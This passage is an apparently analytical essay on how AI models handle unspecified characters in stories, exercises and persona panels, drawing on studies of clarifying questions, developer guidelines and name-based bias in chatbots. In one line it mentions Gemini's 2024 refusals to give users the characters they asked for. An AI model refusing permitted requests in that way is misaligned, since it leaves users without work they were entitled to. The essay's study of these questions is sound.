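A question that takes 15 seconds to read and answer isn't worth asking for the story, but it's easily worth asking for the exercises and the persona panel. One answer covers all 200 problems in the exercises, and a teacher who dislikes the names would otherwise have to recheck every page. A model is also more likely to get the persona panel wrong, because it can't guess whether the team's customers are American teenagers or Korean pensioners.

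Few of the useful questions mention race or gender. For the exercises, the model could ask where the pupils live and how old they are. For the panel, it should ask which customers the personas represent, whether the team has data on them, and whether the panel needs extra personas from any small group.

The calculation leaves out mistakes that nobody notices. A product team that never discovers its panel is wrong spends no time fixing it but may design the wrong product. Counting such mistakes would strengthen the case for asking. The calculation also leaves out effects on anyone other than the user. If most parents accept whatever hero they get, asking will hardly change the overall mix of characters, so asking can't replace a decision about defaults.

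### Fewer and better questions

In the same study, M R and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask questions about a requested picture before an image generator drew it. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description. They rewarded it according to the share of the missing details that appeared in its final description.

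When the simulated user answered every question, the untrained model recovered 28% of the missing details and the trained model recovered 78%. Both recovered about 14% when they couldn't ask anything, so the training had improved the model's questions without improving its guesses.

The researchers then had 76 people use both versions to recreate photographs, over 456 rounds. Participants wrote a request, answered questions one at a time and stopped when they liked. They gave an average of 2.8 answers per round with the trained model and 4.9 with the other, and the trained model's results were closer to the originals. Its rounds were also shorter, at 440 seconds compared with 534, although participants read and wrote more words in total. The trained model had no clear advantage when people answered only one question or none.

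This is good evidence that a few well-chosen questions can work better than a larger number of poor ones, at least when the user knows the answers. Every participant had a photograph to copy, so most questions had a correct reply. A teacher ordering exercises can similarly answer questions about the class, because it exists. But someone who asks for a story often has no finished character in mind and may want the model to invent one. M R and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to decisions that users want to leave to the assistant.

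The study also suggests that users will answer only a few questions. Across both versions, participants gave a median of three answers per round, even though they were paid hourly and could earn a bonus. If a user will answer three questions about a story, a model that asks about gender, race and disability will have no questions left for the plot.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a section on gaps in requests. A model should weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and look for the answer in the context before it asks. These are some of the examples:

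| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any shared memories |
| Popular colleges in "Rochester" | Assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless it already knows which one the user supports |
| A developer's code to translate, with no runtime environment given | Choose one and get on with it |
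| Questions for "my nurse" before a procedure | Write "your nurse" and avoid "her" |

The model should ask about the card because it is for a real husband, and a generic card would be little use. A story about an engineer can be excellent without more information, so it is closer to the colleges example. OpenAI's general rule supports this. The model should make an attempt and mention what would help it do better, unless a wrong assumption would cause too much trouble or the task is too unclear.

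The nurse example comes closest to an unspecified character, but it doesn't apply well to fiction. "Her" could be false of the user's nurse, who is a real person, but not of a fictional nurse whose gender hasn't been specified.

The rules on asking are guidelines, the lowest of OpenAI's five levels of authority, so developers and users can override them. OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025, but its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these rules in the December 2025 or August 2026 updates.

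OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it expects models to fill in details themselves when they work as agents. An agent that builds a panel of personas overnight has no user to ask, so it should settle which population the panel represents before it starts, or take this from the customer data of the company it is working for.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and is used in its training. When announcing it, Anthropic said it generally prefers broad principles to specific rules, because a model can apply a rule badly in a situation nobody foresaw. For unspecified characters, that approach would leave Claude to judge when a question is worth asking. This makes sense for a decision that depends so much on the purpose of the request, but it also makes the behaviour harder to check. Anthropic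 concedes that rules are more predictable and easier to test.

### Guess first, then make it easy to change

For a single story, the simplest compromise is for the model to write it and change the character if the user objects. The user loses no time if the guess was fine, and many people find it easier to react to a draft than to specify a character in advance. The rewrite should change only what the user asked for. For example, if a parent wants the dragon keeper to be a boy, he should still work out why the dragon is ill.

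The model doesn't need to tell users after every story that they can ask for changes, since most already know. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teaser-style endings such as "If you want…". Routinely offering to change the hero's race would irritate people for the same reason, and would draw attention to race just as a question does.

Stating an assumption is more useful when the user may rely on the mix of people. With the exercises, the model could add one line: "I used names common in British schools, split evenly between girls and boys." With the personas, it should name the population, the source of the figures and their date, so that the product team can correct the assumption before anyone relies on it. A story rarely needs such a note, because the reader can see who the characters are.

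Some products can show the assumption even earlier. According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-5.4 Thinking can present a plan that the user can correct while the model is still working. For a long story, the plan could include a cast list, so a novelist could change the engineer before the model has written forty pages.

Saved preferences spare users from repeating the same correction. A parent could specify that some of the heroes should be deaf, and a teacher could save the region where the pupils live. ChatGPT already lets users write lasting instructions and choose settings such as its warmth and use of emoji. Preferences work best if they let users specify proportions, because an instruction like "Always make the hero a girl" would give a child a girl hero in every story, even long after the parent has forgotten the setting.

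Operators, the businesses that build products on a model, can set preferences too. A children's publisher could choose and publish a target distribution for the characters in its story app. But OpenAI ranks an operator's instructions above a user's, so a carelessly worded instruction could stop a parent from getting the hero they asked for. Operators should word such preferences as defaults that apply only to attributes the user hasn't specified, which would avoid the kind of refusal that angered Gemini's users in 2024.

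### What a user's name changed in 2024

A model could also try to infer a preference from the information it has about the user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether OpenAI's models were already doing something like this with users' names. At the time, ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats, usually from its memory or the user's profile.

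The researchers took the first messages of real chats and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies, such as one for Melissa and one for Anthony, without being told which was which. The study covered 66 tasks, including writing stories, and six models, several of which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT.

In stories, the main character's gender leaned slightly towards the user's. GPT-4o picked the story for the female-named user as the one that "often uses female pronouns for the main character" in 52.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. If each story either has a female lead or doesn't, the gap between the two groups of users is

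52.7 − 47.3 = 5.4 percentage points

So if 45% of stories for users with men's names had female leads, about 50% of stories for users with women's names would. That effect is small, and much smaller than the one Zheng and colleagues found when they switched from English to Chinese prompts. Stories for users with female names were also slightly more emotional and whimsical, and those for users with male names slightly darker, but GPT-4o's labels for features like these often differed from people's.

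Eloundou and colleagues also measured harmful stereotypes, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Because replies vary by chance, they subtracted the reverse cases:

net rate = stereotyped pairs − pairs with the same stereotype reversed

Story writing had the highest rate of any task. The rate for story writing was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, but every other model was below 1% on all tasks. Human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4o about gender stereotypes (a correlation of 0.86) but agreed much less about stereotypes for Hispanic names (0.34).

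A model can have a low net rate and still write stereotyped stories. If it made every engineer a man for Mary and John alike, the two rates would cancel and it would score zero. The test measures only whether a model treats users differently, so it has to be used alongside a count of the characters.

Across 19 tasks, reinforcement learning, a late stage of post-training, cut stereotyped differences in responses to different users to between a third and a twelfth of their earlier size. Other studies found that post-training makes a model's outputs more alike. These findings can both be true, since a model that gives nearly everyone the same hero can't vary him much by the user's name.

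The study used only English prompts, two genders and four racial groups, with mostly American names. It also varied only the name, so it couldn't detect whether a model adapts to a user's spelling, slang or choice of topic.

### Should the hero resemble the user?

One good reason to match characters to the user is that readers from small groups rarely see characters like themselves in stories that follow population shares. Eloundou and colleagues accept that demographic personalisation could sometimes serve users better, but point out that names don't reliably reveal who somebody is.

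A user's name is an especially poor guide to who should appear in a story, because the user is often not the reader. A father called David may want a story for his daughter, and a teacher called Mrs Lee may need one for thirty children in Leeds. Even when the user is the reader, a surname can come from marriage or adoption rather than ancestry.

One of the study's examples shows how a name can mislead a model about what the user wants. A user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's choice between the two shifted with the user's name. The difference disappeared when "5" was replaced with "some", so the name was not a dependable clue. The model should have asked which subject the user meant.

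Matching also requires profiling, because the software has to guess a user's race or religion to give them a hero who shares it. Many people would not want it to do that, and mistakes would feel personal. A Korean hero chosen because of the reader's surname implies something about the reader, unlike one chosen at random. The same study found that models sometimes recommended Asian restaurants to people with Asian-sounding names, which might reasonably annoy a user who wanted a different kind of food.

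The biggest drawback of matching characters to the user is that it narrows what each person reads. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are women and it always matches the hero's gender to the user's. An audit of ten thousand stories would show a perfect gender balance, but each user would read only about heroes of their own gender. If the chatbot matched race as well, White users would never get a hero of another race unless they asked. Gillespie had these readers in mind when arguing that people also need to meet characters unlike themselves.

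When users state their preferences, a model can provide most of the benefit of personalized characters without guessing. For example, a Muslim family can ask for Muslim heroes in some of its stories, so the software doesn't have to infer anyone's religion from a name.

Location is a more acceptable cue if the model uses it to choose the setting and not to infer the reader's identity. A user in Makhanda who asks for a story about an engineer would probably prefer a bridge in the Eastern Cape to one in New York, and can easily say otherwise. The model can then draw the engineer's gender and race as it would for anyone else in the town, regardless of the name on the user's account.
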